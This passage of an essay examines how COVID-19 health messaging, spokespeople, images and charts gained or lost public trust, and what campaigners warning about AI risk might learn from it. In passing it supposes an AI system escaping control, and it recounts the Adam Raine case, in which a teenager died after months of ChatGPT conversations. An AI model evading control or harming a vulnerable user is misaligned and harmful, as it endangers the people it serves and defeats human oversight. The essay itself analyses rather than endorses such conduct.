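The trials also suggest that a campaign can spread its message across many speakers without losing much. Abu-Akel and colleagues thought several spokespeople might be needed to reach different parts of the population. Using several also makes a campaign harder to discredit, because an opponent can spend months attacking one famous doctor but would struggle to do the same to a dozen unknown ones. At a July briefing, Trump complained that Fauci's approval was so much higher than his own. Axios' *Trump asks why he doesn't have a high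 coronavirus approval rating* (2020) noted that White House officials were by then trying to discredit Fauci over his early statements about the virus. In Fox News' *Voters say yes to face masks, no to rallies*, 80% of Democrats still approved of Fauci, but only 65% of Republicans did.

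## How health spokespeople lost trust

Republicans and Democrats stopped agreeing about Fauci within about five months. When KFF repeated its question between 28 August and 3 September 2020, Republican trust had fallen sharply and Democratic trust had risen slightly, leaving the parties 38 points apart. KFF (2022) found that Republican trust in what he said about vaccines had roughly halved again. Rasmussen Reports (2021) found a similar gap when it asked voters whether they viewed him favourably. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has the longest run of figures, in *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Federal Health Officials Items* (2026), but only for the public as a whole.

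| When | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2020 | Trust on coronavirus (KFF) | 78% | 80% | 77% |
| Early September 2020 | Trust on coronavirus (KFF) | 68% | 86% | 48% |
| December 2020 | Trust on vaccines (KFF) | – | – | 47% |
| April 2021 | Confidence on COVID-19 (Annenberg) | 71% | – | – |
| May 2021 | Favourable view, likely voters (Rasmussen Reports) | – | 79% | 32% |
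| April 2022 | Trust on vaccines (KFF) | 53% | – | 25% |
| January 2023 | Confidence on COVID-19 (Annenberg) | 63% | – | – |
| October 2023 | Confidence on public health (Annenberg) | 60% | – | – |
| April 2026 | Confidence on public health (Annenberg) | 55% | – | – |
| August 2026 | Confidence on public health (Annenberg) | 50% | – | – |

Only rows with the same question are strictly comparable. The best guide to recent opinion by party is the Angus Reid Institute's *Americans more likely to trust Fauci than RFK Jr* (2026). In it, 49% of Americans thought Fauci's pandemic advice was well-intentioned, but 64% of self-described MAGA Republicans thought he had acted in bad faith.

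More than half of the drop in Republicans' trust in him came between April and August 2020, while Democrats were warming to him. Any explanation has to account for both the timing and the difference between the parties.

### The change of advice on masks

On 8 March 2020, Fauci told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that there was no reason for people to be walking around with masks. When the CDC reversed its advice on 3 April, Fauci supported the change. He later explained that officials had feared the public would buy up masks that hospitals needed, and had not realised how often people without symptoms spread the virus. Critics focused on the concern about supply, because it suggested that he had been protecting the supply of masks while the public thought he was telling them whether masks worked.

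The reversal itself does not seem to have reduced trust in Fauci, because that loss should have come quickly and in both parties. He was still popular with both parties in Quinnipiac's poll of early April, taken as the advice was changing, and Democrats trusted him more in September than in March. Nor were Republicans angry that he had endorsed masks too late. In KFF's September poll, 36% of them thought wearing a mask was harmful, compared with 7% of Democrats. Those Republicans were closer to Fauci's advice in March than to his later advice, so they probably disliked the new advice more than the inconsistency.

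Fauci's reversal on masks gave his opponents something to use against him, and it gave people who already resented masks a respectable reason to distrust him. He talked about the mask shortage in an interview in June, and in July White House officials included his early remark about masks among the statements they circulated against him.

Among Democrats, the reversal may have damaged trust in the CDC more than trust in Fauci. Their trust in the agency fell from 86% to 74% over the same months. But the CDC had also sent out faulty virus tests in February, and many Democrats suspected the White House of interfering with its advice.

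### The herd immunity figure

Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak shrinks without further measures. In the simplest model, the share of people who must be immune is

1 − 1/R

where R is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. If R is 3, the share is 67%. If R is 5, it is 80%. Nobody knew R precisely in 2020, so an honest expert could have defended quite a wide range of figures.

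Early in the pandemic, Fauci tended to say that 60 to 70% of people would need to be immune to reach herd immunity. By December 2020 he was saying 75, 80 or even 85%. In an interview published on 24 December, he told the *New York Times* that he had raised the figure partly because of new science and partly because he thought the country was now ready to hear it. He had said 70 to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When more people said they would, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit."

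The interview came too late to explain the first and larger fall in Republican trust. KFF's December survey, which put that trust at 47%, had ended about two weeks earlier. The drop to 25% took another 16 months, during which Fauci became President Biden's chief medical adviser, the administration tried to make large employers require vaccination, and the argument about the virus's origin intensified. The interview may have contributed, but these figures can't show how much. It evidently did not cause a general collapse in trust, since 71% of adults were confident in Fauci the April after the interview.

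Even so, Fauci had admitted choosing a number partly for its effect on the audience. Anyone who tells the public how likely AI is to cause extinction could do the same, because experts' figures differ so widely. A campaigner who picked the figure most likely to move people would eventually have to explain the choice, as Fauci did.

### Attacks by the president and his allies

Trump's criticism fits the dates better. He shared a post calling for Fauci's dismissal on 12 April 2020. In May he called Fauci's caution about reopening schools "not an acceptable answer", and by July his staff were briefing against Fauci. This all came between KFF's two polls, and the people who lost trust were mostly those who followed Trump. Many had also sided with him on hydroxychloroquine. In the September poll, 51% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats believed the drug worked, which meant disagreeing with Fauci.

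Birx gave much the same advice as Fauci but stayed on better terms with the president. In September, 70% of Republicans trusted her, while 48% trusted Fauci.

Trump attacked the CDC far less personally than he attacked Fauci, yet Republican trust in the agency fell from 90% to 60%, almost the same drop as Fauci's. By the summer many Republicans were tired of closed schools and businesses, and they may have turned against everyone they associated with the restrictions. Trump encouraged this, but some of the loss of trust would probably have happened without him.

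Later shifts in trust in the CDC suggest that people judge a health agency partly by who runs it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and brought in new leaders. KFF then found that Democrats' trust in the CDC's vaccine information had fallen from 88% in 2023 to 70%, while Republicans' had risen from 40% to 51%. Trust in the Food and Drug Administration shifted in the same way. The agencies were also starting to change their advice, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new leadership.

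Conservative outlets kept attacking Fauci after Trump left office. Medical Xpress (2022) called the attacks "withering", but confidence in him among all adults fell only from 71% in April 2021 to 65% in January 2022. Perhaps most people the attacks could have persuaded had already stopped trusting him.

### The virus's origin and the 2026 hearing

In the spring of 2020, Fauci said the evidence pointed strongly towards a natural origin for the virus. The idea that it had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan got much more attention a year later. At a hearing on 11 May 2021, the Republican senator Rand Paul accused Fauci of funding gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which Fauci denied. Within a month, Biden had ordered the intelligence agencies to look into the virus's origin again, and journalists had published thousands of Fauci's emails.

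Annenberg surveyed people just before and just after these events. Confidence in Fauci was 71% in April and 68% in June, a difference that could be due to chance. Republicans' confidence had fallen most steeply nearly a year earlier, so the dispute can't have started the decline, though it may well have prolonged it.

In May 2026, 43% of likely voters thought Fauci had not told the truth about government funding for gain-of-function research and 36% thought he had, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026). Only 38% said they were at least somewhat familiar with this kind of research, so many of the 79% with an opinion seem to have based it on how they felt about Fauci.

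Fauci left government at the end of 2022, but the dispute continued. In January 2025 Biden pardoned him for any federal offences since 2014. Paul, by now chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, subpoenaed him anyway. On 29 July 2026 Fauci invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination more than 100 times. ABC News' *Fauci's decision to invoke the Fifth Amendment tees up legal debate* (2026) reports that Republicans argued he had nothing to fear because he had been pardoned. Some legal experts replied that he could still face state charges, that the Trump administration questioned whether Biden's pardons were valid, and that anything he said could lead to a new investigation for false statements. Fauci said that Paul was obsessed with having him prosecuted.

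The same day, Jay Bhattacharya, acting director of the CDC and an opponent of lockdowns since 2020, attacked Fauci's conduct in an interview (CBS News, *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"*, 2026). On 6 August the committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt. Paul hand-delivered the referral to the Justice Department that day instead of seeking a full Senate vote, according to Medical Economics' *Americans still trust Fauci more than Kennedy on public health* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026) later cited a Wall Street Journal report that sceptical officials were holding up the case. On 21 September Brandenburg (2026), in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*, was still urging the department not to prosecute.

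It is unclear whether the hearing reduced trust in Fauci. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,904 adults between 4 and 17 August and found 50% confident in him, 5 points fewer than in April. The drop was statistically significant and followed more than a year of little change, but by the centre's tests the August figure was not significantly different from February's 54%. The survey also doesn't show whether people reacted to Fauci's silence or to the accusations. He had sensible legal reasons for saying nothing, but the public had known him as someone who explained things. Even after the drop, more people had confidence in him than in Kennedy (38%).

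### Birx and the price of access

Birx chose to stay close to the president. In a television interview in March 2020, she praised Trump for being attentive to the scientific literature and the data. At a briefing on 23 April, with Birx sitting a few feet away, Trump wondered aloud whether doctors could treat the virus by getting light or disinfectant inside the body. When he asked her about heat and light, she said "not as a treatment" and said no more. Critics thought she should have corrected him plainly on camera.

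By August, leaders of both parties were attacking Birx. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, said she had no confidence in her. Birx then warned that the virus was "extraordinarily widespread", and Trump called her response to Pelosi "pathetic". In KFF's poll a few weeks later, only 44% of Democrats trusted Birx, far below the Republican figure, whereas Democrats trusted Fauci more than Republicans did. Among all adults, 53% trusted Birx, compared with 68% for Fauci.

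The story that most damaged Birx's personal reputation came after that poll, so it can't explain her low standing with Democrats. Before Thanksgiving 2020, she urged people to keep gatherings to their own household. On 20 December, the Associated Press reported that she had gone to a holiday home in Delaware the day after Thanksgiving with relatives from two households. Birx said she had gone to prepare the house for winter and a possible sale, but acknowledged that they had eaten together. Two days after the report, she said she planned to retire. Fauci, by contrast, had told interviewers that his daughters were staying away that year.

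Birx could defend her choice by pointing to work the public didn't see. In her 2022 memoir, *Silent Invasion*, she describes visiting more than 40 states to press governors for masks and smaller gatherings. When White House staff cut recommendations from her weekly reports to governors, she put them back in less conspicuous places. If her account is accurate, this work may have saved more lives than contradicting Trump on television would have. But when she said in 2021 that the country could have prevented many of the deaths after the first wave, people asked why she hadn't said so at the time.

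Fauci's independence kept him credible with Democrats and many independents, but it also left him with little influence over Trump by the autumn of 2020. Neither doctor kept both influence with the president and the trust of both parties. People who work on safety inside AI companies face a similar choice. They may be able to influence decisions that nobody outside sees, but outsiders can judge them only by what they say and do in public.

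### Dominic Cummings's drive to Durham

No poll tracked Birx's ratings closely enough to show what her trip did to public trust. Britain has much better evidence from a similar case. In late March 2020, Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, drove about 260 miles from London to Durham with his wife, who had been ill, and their young son. The rules required households with symptoms to stay at home. Newspapers broke the story on 22 May. Three days later, Cummings said at a press conference in the Downing Street garden that he did not regret the trip, and Johnson kept him on.

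Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright were already running a large survey of how people were coping with the pandemic. In *The Cummings effect* (2020), they analysed 220,755 responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. Participants rated their confidence in their government's handling of the epidemic from 1 to 7. Confidence fell sharply in England from 22 to 25 May, but without a comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own devolved governments.

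This is stronger evidence of cause than anything in the American polls. The fall began on the day the story broke, and people in Scotland and Wales were living through the same epidemic in the same week. The participants were volunteers, but that doesn't explain why the English ones changed their minds so suddenly. English confidence had already been slipping since Johnson began to ease the lockdown on 10 May, so Cummings widened an existing gap. The effect on behaviour is harder to establish, because the rules were loosening in those weeks and people would have gone out more anyway.

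Cummings's car journey did visible damage within days, whereas the reversal on masks did not, perhaps because nobody needed to understand any science to judge the journey. Millions of people had stayed away from sick or dying relatives and could compare what they had done with what he did.

### Britain's argument about deliberate fear

A second British dispute is about whether the government should have frightened people at all. SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists, advised the government during the pandemic. In a paper dated 22 March 2020, the day before Johnson announced the lockdown, it said that complacent people needed to feel more personally threatened and recommended "hard-hitting emotional messaging". It added that messages must make clear what people could do to reduce the threat.

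The best argument for this advice is that many people still didn't feel at risk while infections were rising fast. The advice also follows Witte's model quite closely by pairing the threat with a remedy. The psychologist Stephen Reicher and several colleagues defended the approach in 2023. They argued that a warning leaves people helpless on its own, but empowers them if they also know how to stay safe and have the means to do it.

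Dodsworth, Ahearne and colleagues (2024), in *The Three Rs of Fear Messaging in a Global Pandemic*, argue that the advice was wrong and harmful. They make several distinct complaints:

- Many of the supposedly complacent people were young and healthy and had judged their own risk correctly.
- A 2013 review, which SPI-B itself cited, had recommended against threatening messages in the mass media.
- Fear may have worsened anxiety and depression, especially among the young, and left some people compulsively checking for symptoms and avoiding others long after they needed to.
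- Frightened people pay attention to the emotional part of a message and remember less of the useful information.
- Slogans such as "Don't kill Granny", used in the city of Preston, burdened children with guilt for deaths they could not have prevented.
- The public never consented to the government working on its emotions, and might trust the government less on finding out.

The first complaint leaves out the risk of infecting others. A healthy 25-year-old could be right about the danger to himself and still pass the virus to his grandmother. That justified telling him about her risk, but not exaggerating his own. The second complaint is stronger, because SPI-B rated using the media to raise people's sense of threat as highly acceptable but did not address the review's conclusion.

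The evidence that the messages harmed mental health is weak. Anxiety and depression rose, but people were also losing relatives, jobs, school and company, and Dodsworth and colleagues cite no study that separates the effect of the messages from these losses. Dorison and colleagues' experiment supports part of their case, since the more frightening wording made people more anxious and hardly changed what they intended to do. But it was a brief test of wording, so it can't show that a campaign caused lasting illness. Dodsworth and colleagues also predict a loss of trust, but they have no measurement like Fancourt's that ties a fall in confidence to the messages.

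They are not neutral either. Laura Dodsworth wrote a 2021 book accusing the government of using fear as a weapon. The paper presents the British response to AIDS in the 1980s as a model of communication without fear, but the campaign's best-known television advertisement showed "AIDS" being chiselled into a tombstone.

SPI-B's share of the blame is uncertain. James Rubin, who chaired the group, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that the wording was unfortunate and that other SPI-B papers put more emphasis on education. He said many policymakers were keen on frightening messages and that the group had limited success in countering this. The government also aimed its campaigns at everyone, not just the complacent.

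Rubin also said that SPI-B had not considered the ethics of its advice because it expected a separate ethics group to do so. Dodsworth and colleagues reply that the ethics group had little say in how the government managed the pandemic. If both are right, the government ran a national campaign of fear without anyone properly considering whether it should. Campaigners on AI have no ethics group to defer to, and their judgement is harder because experts disagree about how worried the public ought to be.

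### Doctors, scientists and the wider loss of trust

Americans lost trust in physicians and hospitals, not only in famous health spokespeople. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and Uslu, 2024) reports on 24 waves of an internet survey with 443,455 American respondents. The share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. People with less trust were less likely to have been vaccinated against COVID-19 and flu.

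The survey can't show that Fauci, masks or lockdowns caused this loss of trust. Trust may have been unusually high at the start, in April 2020, when people were applauding nurses from their windows. Respondents who explained their distrust often complained that hospitals put money before patients or gave poor care, and neither complaint has much to do with public health messages. The link with vaccination also doesn't show that distrust made people refuse vaccines. Some may have rejected the vaccine first, for political reasons, and then lost trust in the doctors who kept recommending it.

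People still trust their own doctors. In August 2026, 87% of Americans were confident in the public health information they got from their main healthcare provider, almost exactly the same share as two years earlier. The two surveys can both be right, because someone can think well of her own doctor but poorly of hospitals, and "somewhat confident" is a weaker answer than "a lot" of trust.

Suspicion about scientists' motives may do more harm than a general lack of confidence in them. In *The belief that politics drive scientific research*, McLaughlin, Mewhirter and Sanders surveyed 12,037 Americans in August and September 2020. They asked how far people agreed that scientists' political motives drive a lot of research. They also asked how safe people would feel doing seven things, such as shopping, eating in a restaurant or voting in person, and used the answers to score perceived risk from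 0 to 10. After adjusting for party, approval of Trump, health, education and other factors, they estimated a score of 4.74 for people most convinced that politics drives research and 6.16 for those least convinced. Confidence in the people running the scientific community made no significant difference once they accounted for the other measures.

McLaughlin and colleagues write as though suspicion lowers people's sense of danger, but they surveyed each person only once. A man who feels safe in a restaurant, and keeps hearing scientists tell him to stay out of it, may conclude that they have a political motive. Something the researchers did not fully measure, such as the programmes people watched, could also cause both the suspicion and the sense of safety. The finding does fit what happened to Fauci. Many Republicans came to question his motives as well as his advice, and once people think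 an expert has a hidden motive, a correct prediction won't necessarily win them back.

Some of the recent loss of trust in health agencies has little to do with communication in 2020. The Annenberg Public Policy Center dates the latest significant fall in confidence in the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health to 2025, after Kennedy took charge of them. Trust in state and local health departments has also fallen. PBS reported a 2026 poll in which 66% of Americans trusted their state health department and 70% their local one, down from about 80% and 82% a year earlier.

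## Images, graphs and named victims

People who warned the public about the coronavirus in early 2020 were describing something too small to see, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Until someone they knew fell ill, most people depended on pictures to get an idea of what it was and what it did. Campaigners on AI have a harder job, because the disaster they warn about hasn't happened.

### The red spikes and the army trucks

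In late January 2020, the CDC asked two of its medical illustrators, Alissa Eckert and Dan Higgins, for a picture of the new virus that would catch the public's attention. They took the shapes of its proteins from a scientific database, arranged them on a sphere with 3D software and finished in about a week. Their grey ball with red spikes soon appeared behind newsreaders all over the world.

Eckert and Higgins based the shapes on the science but had to invent much of the rest. A virus is smaller than a wavelength of visible light, so it has no colour in the ordinary sense. They made the spikes red to stand out against the grey. They gave the surface a texture that people could imagine touching, and used strong shadows to make the virus look serious. They showed one particle close up instead of many inside a lung.

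The picture made the danger recognisable, but it didn't show people how ill the virus would make them or what to do about it. Its effect on behaviour is impossible to isolate, because almost everyone saw it in the same weeks as the news of the first deaths.

A photograph from Bergamo, in northern Italy, needed much less explanation. On the evening of 18 March, army trucks drove through the city carrying coffins to other towns because the local crematorium couldn't keep up. A resident took the best-known picture of the convoy from his balcony. It shows no bodies, but anyone could understand that a rich city had more dead than it could handle. Italy later made 18 March its day of remembrance for victims of the epidemic.

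The timing makes it unlikely that the photograph frightened other countries into lockdown. Italy had locked down nine days before the convoy, and California issued its stay-at-home order the day after it. At most, the picture helped people accept decisions that governments were already making.

When pictures are this powerful, people also share fake and mislabelled ones. A photograph of rows of coffins was shared as a scene from Italy's epidemic, but it showed the coffins of migrants who drowned off Lampedusa in 2013. Such mistakes help people who want to dismiss the real pictures, and some Italians later claimed that the Bergamo convoy was staged.

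### Flattening the curve

The best-known graph of the pandemic plots the number of people ill over time as two humps. The tall, early hump shows an epidemic that nobody tries to slow. The low, late and wide one shows the same epidemic when people keep apart. CDC planners published a version for influenza in 2007, and *The Economist* redrew it in late February 2020. Drew Harris, a public health researcher in Philadelphia, then added a dashed line across the middle to show how many patients hospitals can treat. The tall hump rises far above the line and the low one stays under it.

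The simplest mathematical model of an epidemic shows why the humps differ so much. In terms of R, the measure of contagiousness behind the herd immunity figures, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R

With R at 3, 30% of the population is infected at the peak. If people halve their contacts and R falls to 1.5, the peak is about 6%. The share of the population ever infected also falls, from 94% to 58%, although many versions of the graph gave the impression that the same number of people would fall ill either way.

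To understand this drawing, a viewer has to see that the two humps are alternative futures, and that which one happens depends on how many people stay at home. She has to connect cancelling a party with a hospital bed that someone else might need in a month, and accept that the epidemic lasts longer in the better future. This is a lot to take from a sketch, but it contains what a warning needs under Witte's model. The tall hump is the threat, the low one is the remedy, and the gap between them is the reason to think the remedy works.

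The sketch usually had no numbers, which hid how far the epidemic could exceed hospital capacity. Six per cent of Americans is about 20 million people infected at once. If one in a hundred of them needed intensive care, they would need roughly twice as many intensive-care beds as the country had. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach objected in March 2020 that the dashed line belonged close to the bottom of the graph, and that countries would have to stop the epidemic rather than spread it out. He was right about the line, but a graph drawn to scale might have persuaded fewer people that staying at home would help.

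There is little direct evidence that the graph changed behaviour. Sanchez and Dunning found that showing people a clip of Fauci explaining it made no significant difference to the precautions they planned to take.

### What people read in a chart

Newspapers also printed daily charts of cases and deaths, and had to choose between a linear and a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, equal distances up the axis represent equal numbers of deaths. On a logarithmic scale, they represent equal multiples, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a steepening curve on a linear chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one. Epidemiologists often prefer the logarithmic scale because any bend in the line shows that the growth rate is rising or falling.

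Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, tested whether the public could read both linear and logarithmic graphs. They showed 2,074 Americans a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April. Half the participants saw it on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. Participants had to say in which of two recent periods deaths had risen more, answer a similar question about an invented infection, and predict the US death total a week later.

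| | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about US deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Made an accurate prediction | 41% | 30% |

Deaths rose more in the second period, but the logarithmic line was less steep there, and most people seem to have judged by the slope. People who saw the logarithmic chart also tended to predict too many deaths, so misreading the chart did not simply make them complacent.

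The evidence is much weaker for Romano and colleagues' other conclusion, that the scale changed how worried people were and which policies they wanted. Before adjustment, the two groups did not differ significantly in support for closing businesses, how long to keep them closed, willingness to wear a mask, or support for a tax to pay for masks. The difference in worry was small enough to be chance (p = 0.08). Differences in policy preferences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how well people had understood the chart, which itself depended heavily on the scale. Only one in ten people could read the logarithmic chart of the invented infection, and they were probably unusually good with numbers. Comparing them with the 92% who could read the linear version loses much of the benefit of assigning charts at random.

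A Canadian experiment suggests that the simple comparison is more reliable. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 people a linear chart of cases, a logarithmic chart or no chart between 3 and 5 April. Support for staying at home and the date by which people expected to return to work were essentially the same in all three groups. More than half of the participants already gave confinement the highest possible score, so a chart had little room to increase support. Participants had also been seeing such charts in the news for weeks.

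Logarithmic charts can help with one task, which is anticipating where a fast-growing epidemic is heading. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people did this better with them, because a straight line is easier to extend than a curve. By mid-April the American death count was no longer a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which may be why Romano's participants did badly when they tried to extend it.

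Explaining the growth in words seems to have done more for public support than changing the graph's scale. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in late March. People tended to think the virus was adding a similar number of cases each day, when cases were multiplying. Participants warned about this mistake made better estimates and became more supportive of social distancing. Learning that the danger is growing much faster than they thought gives people a new reason to act, which they don't get from seeing a familiar number on a different axis.

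### Tom Hanks and the president

On 11 March 2020, Tom Hanks announced that he and his wife, Rita Wilson, had caught COVID-19. Jessica Myrick and Jessica Willoughby asked people how the news had affected them. Some said it made the virus seem real, more serious and more likely to infect them. People who identified with Hanks were more likely to say it had changed their thinking or behaviour. But the World Health Organization declared a pandemic the same day and the National Basketball Association suspended its season that evening, and people are not very good at working out which of several events changed their minds.

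Hanks may have been more useful as a patient than as an adviser. In the experiment by Abu-Akel and colleagues a fortnight later, people were less willing to share advice on distancing when it carried his name. An actor has no special knowledge of epidemics, which may matter when he gives advice but not when he is an example of someone who fell ill.

Trump's illness gave researchers a better test, because he was the country's most prominent sceptic. He announced on 2 October 2020 that he had tested positive, and spent three nights in hospital. In *COVID-19 risk perception and hoax beliefs in the US* (2022), Tanase, Kerr and colleagues happened to have just finished surveying Americans about the virus, and they put the same questions to new samples in mid-October.

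One pair of surveys, with 1,356 people in total, measured how risky the virus seemed, including how serious it would be to catch. Among both conservatives and liberals, the answers were practically the same before and after the announcement. The other pair, with 2,140 people, measured belief that the pandemic was a hoax, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 6 ("definitely"). Liberals' answers did not change. Among people who placed themselves at the two most conservative points of a seven-point political scale, this belief was about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower afterwards.

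So some conservatives may have accepted that the virus was real but not that it was especially dangerous. Trump's behaviour helps explain this. He projected confidence throughout, and on leaving hospital told Americans not to be afraid of COVID. His supporters had also seen him catch the disease and recover at 74. Tanase and colleagues also point out that younger people could assume his case had little bearing on their own risk.

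The evidence is fairly weak. Tanase and colleagues did not plan the comparison in advance, and they questioned different people before and after, so they did not observe anyone changing their mind. They also put the questions about risk and about the hoax to separate samples. But the pattern is believable, and it matters for AI. If an AI system escaped control and the company fixed the problem within days, doubters could accept that such incidents happen and still conclude that they are nothing to worry about.

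### What a picture of AI could show

AI campaigners have no equivalent of the Bergamo trucks. Extinction would leave nobody to photograph it, and a data centre running a system that was about to cause it might look like any other from the outside.

Film-makers have often depicted the danger from AI as robots. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* have helped people imagine losing control of AI, but argues that the killer robots and charismatic heroes make audiences feel that the whole subject belongs with superhero villains. The paper offers no experiment to support this, and the films may equally have made the idea easier to accept. But the robots do mislead people about the danger. The systems that worry researchers are software, which could act through the internet and through people and, unlike a robot, has no body to shoot.

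Another possibility is a chart like the one the evaluation group METR published in March 2025. It showed that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Anyone who prints such a chart must choose a linear or logarithmic scale, as newspapers did in 2020, and if Romano's results are any guide, many readers will misjudge a logarithmic version.

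The chart also lacks the two features that made the epidemic drawing useful. It has no dashed line to mark how much capability is too much, and no second, lower curve to show what would happen if people acted. A designer could add a line for the most capable system that engineers can reliably control, and a lower curve for the effect of an international pause. But nobody knows where the line belongs, and experts would dispute it much more fiercely than they disputed the number of hospital beds.

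### Anthropic's burning house

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic ran a television advertisement with very dark images. It opens on a burning house. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes one voice asking whether AI can be trusted, over footage of software scanning the faces in a crowd. Another asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the next shot is a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), that people had many hard questions about AI and that its job was to address them. The advertisement ran during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland, so it reached many people who don't follow AI news.

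About halfway through, the questions become hopeful, and people wonder whether AI could cure diseases or help them be better teachers and mothers. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* reported that many viewers disliked hearing such questions from a company that was itself building the technology quickly. One person commented on Instagram that the gloom in the first half was the company's business model. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that he had thought the advertisement was satire. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* found YouTube comments ranging from "dystopian marketing slop" to "the greatest commercial I've ever seen".

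Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, thinks Anthropic made a mistake that airlines learned to avoid long ago, because a company that talks about safety mainly reminds its customers of danger. Gioino argues that viewers came away thinking that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopia. By the 1930s, airlines were keeping mountains, night flights, open water and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, and then a bomb destroyed Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988.

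Gioino cites no survey of viewers, and online comments come from the few people who felt strongly enough to write them. If the argument is right, it is bad news for a company trying to sell a product, but perhaps good news for a campaigner trying to make the public worry. Their aims are opposite, so the airlines' experience is a poor guide for campaigners. Campaigners should notice that the advertisement gave frightened viewers nothing to do, such as a law to support or somebody to write to. It raised the question of who would hit the brakes and then moved on to more cheerful subjects, and the accompanying website let people listen to other people's questions.

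### Adam Raine

The story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, has come closest to giving the danger of AI a human face. He killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and newspapers printed his photograph and parts of the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses the rise in worldwide searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" in August 2025 as one of its main pieces of evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" had peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, but they started from a very low base, and searches for regulation did not rise with them. An international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in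 August 2025, but the paper treats that as a by-product of interest in the suicide.

Google reports searches relative to their own peak, so these figures don't show how many people searched, and people who look up a regulation aren't necessarily demanding one. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots and children that week, which could explain some of the interest in regulation. Searches for "AI suicide" had risen twice before, after the deaths of a Belgian man in 2023 and of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in 2024, without a comparable rise in searches for regulation. Perhaps the third death made people see a pattern, or perhaps far more families were using chatbots by then.

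Psychologists have long thought that a single named victim moves people more than a large number. In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to help Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, as to help millions of hungry people described in statistics. A larger replication in 2023 found no such difference, so the effect is less dependable than campaigners tend to assume. The *New York Times* tried to combine the two approaches in May 2020, when it filled its front page with the names of hundreds of the dead and a few words about each.

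Named victims have helped get laws passed on narrower harms from AI. Two teenage girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, campaigned after classmates used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such pictures a crime and requires websites to remove them. Raine's father testified to the Senate in September 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month. In each case the remedy closely matched the harm to the victim. Extinction has no victims yet, so campaigners trying to prevent it who borrow Raine's story are likely to get better protection for teenagers, which is worth having but isn't their goal.

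### *The Day After* and the documentaries

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about what a nuclear war does to people in Kansas and Missouri. It showed missiles leaving their silos behind farmhouses, and then survivors dying of radiation sickness. President Reagan had watched it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. People who want a film about AI to have a similar effect often cite it.

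*From Catastrophic to Concrete* counts the film among those that changed public opinion, but the evidence is mixed. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear policy. Many people were already frightened of nuclear war, and a million had marched against it in New York the year before. The film may have mattered more for its effect on Reagan, though he already disliked nuclear weapons and several other things pushed him towards arms control in the following years.

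A film about AI would start from a weaker position, because its audience would have no memory of anything like Hiroshima. Its scriptwriter would also have to convince viewers that a helpful program could start harming them and that nobody could switch it off, whereas a scriptwriter in 1983 didn't have to explain why a missile kills people. Opponents of nuclear weapons had a simple demand, which two governments could meet by agreeing to a freeze on building more of them. No broadcast now reaches 100 million Americans unless it is a sporting event or something close to one.

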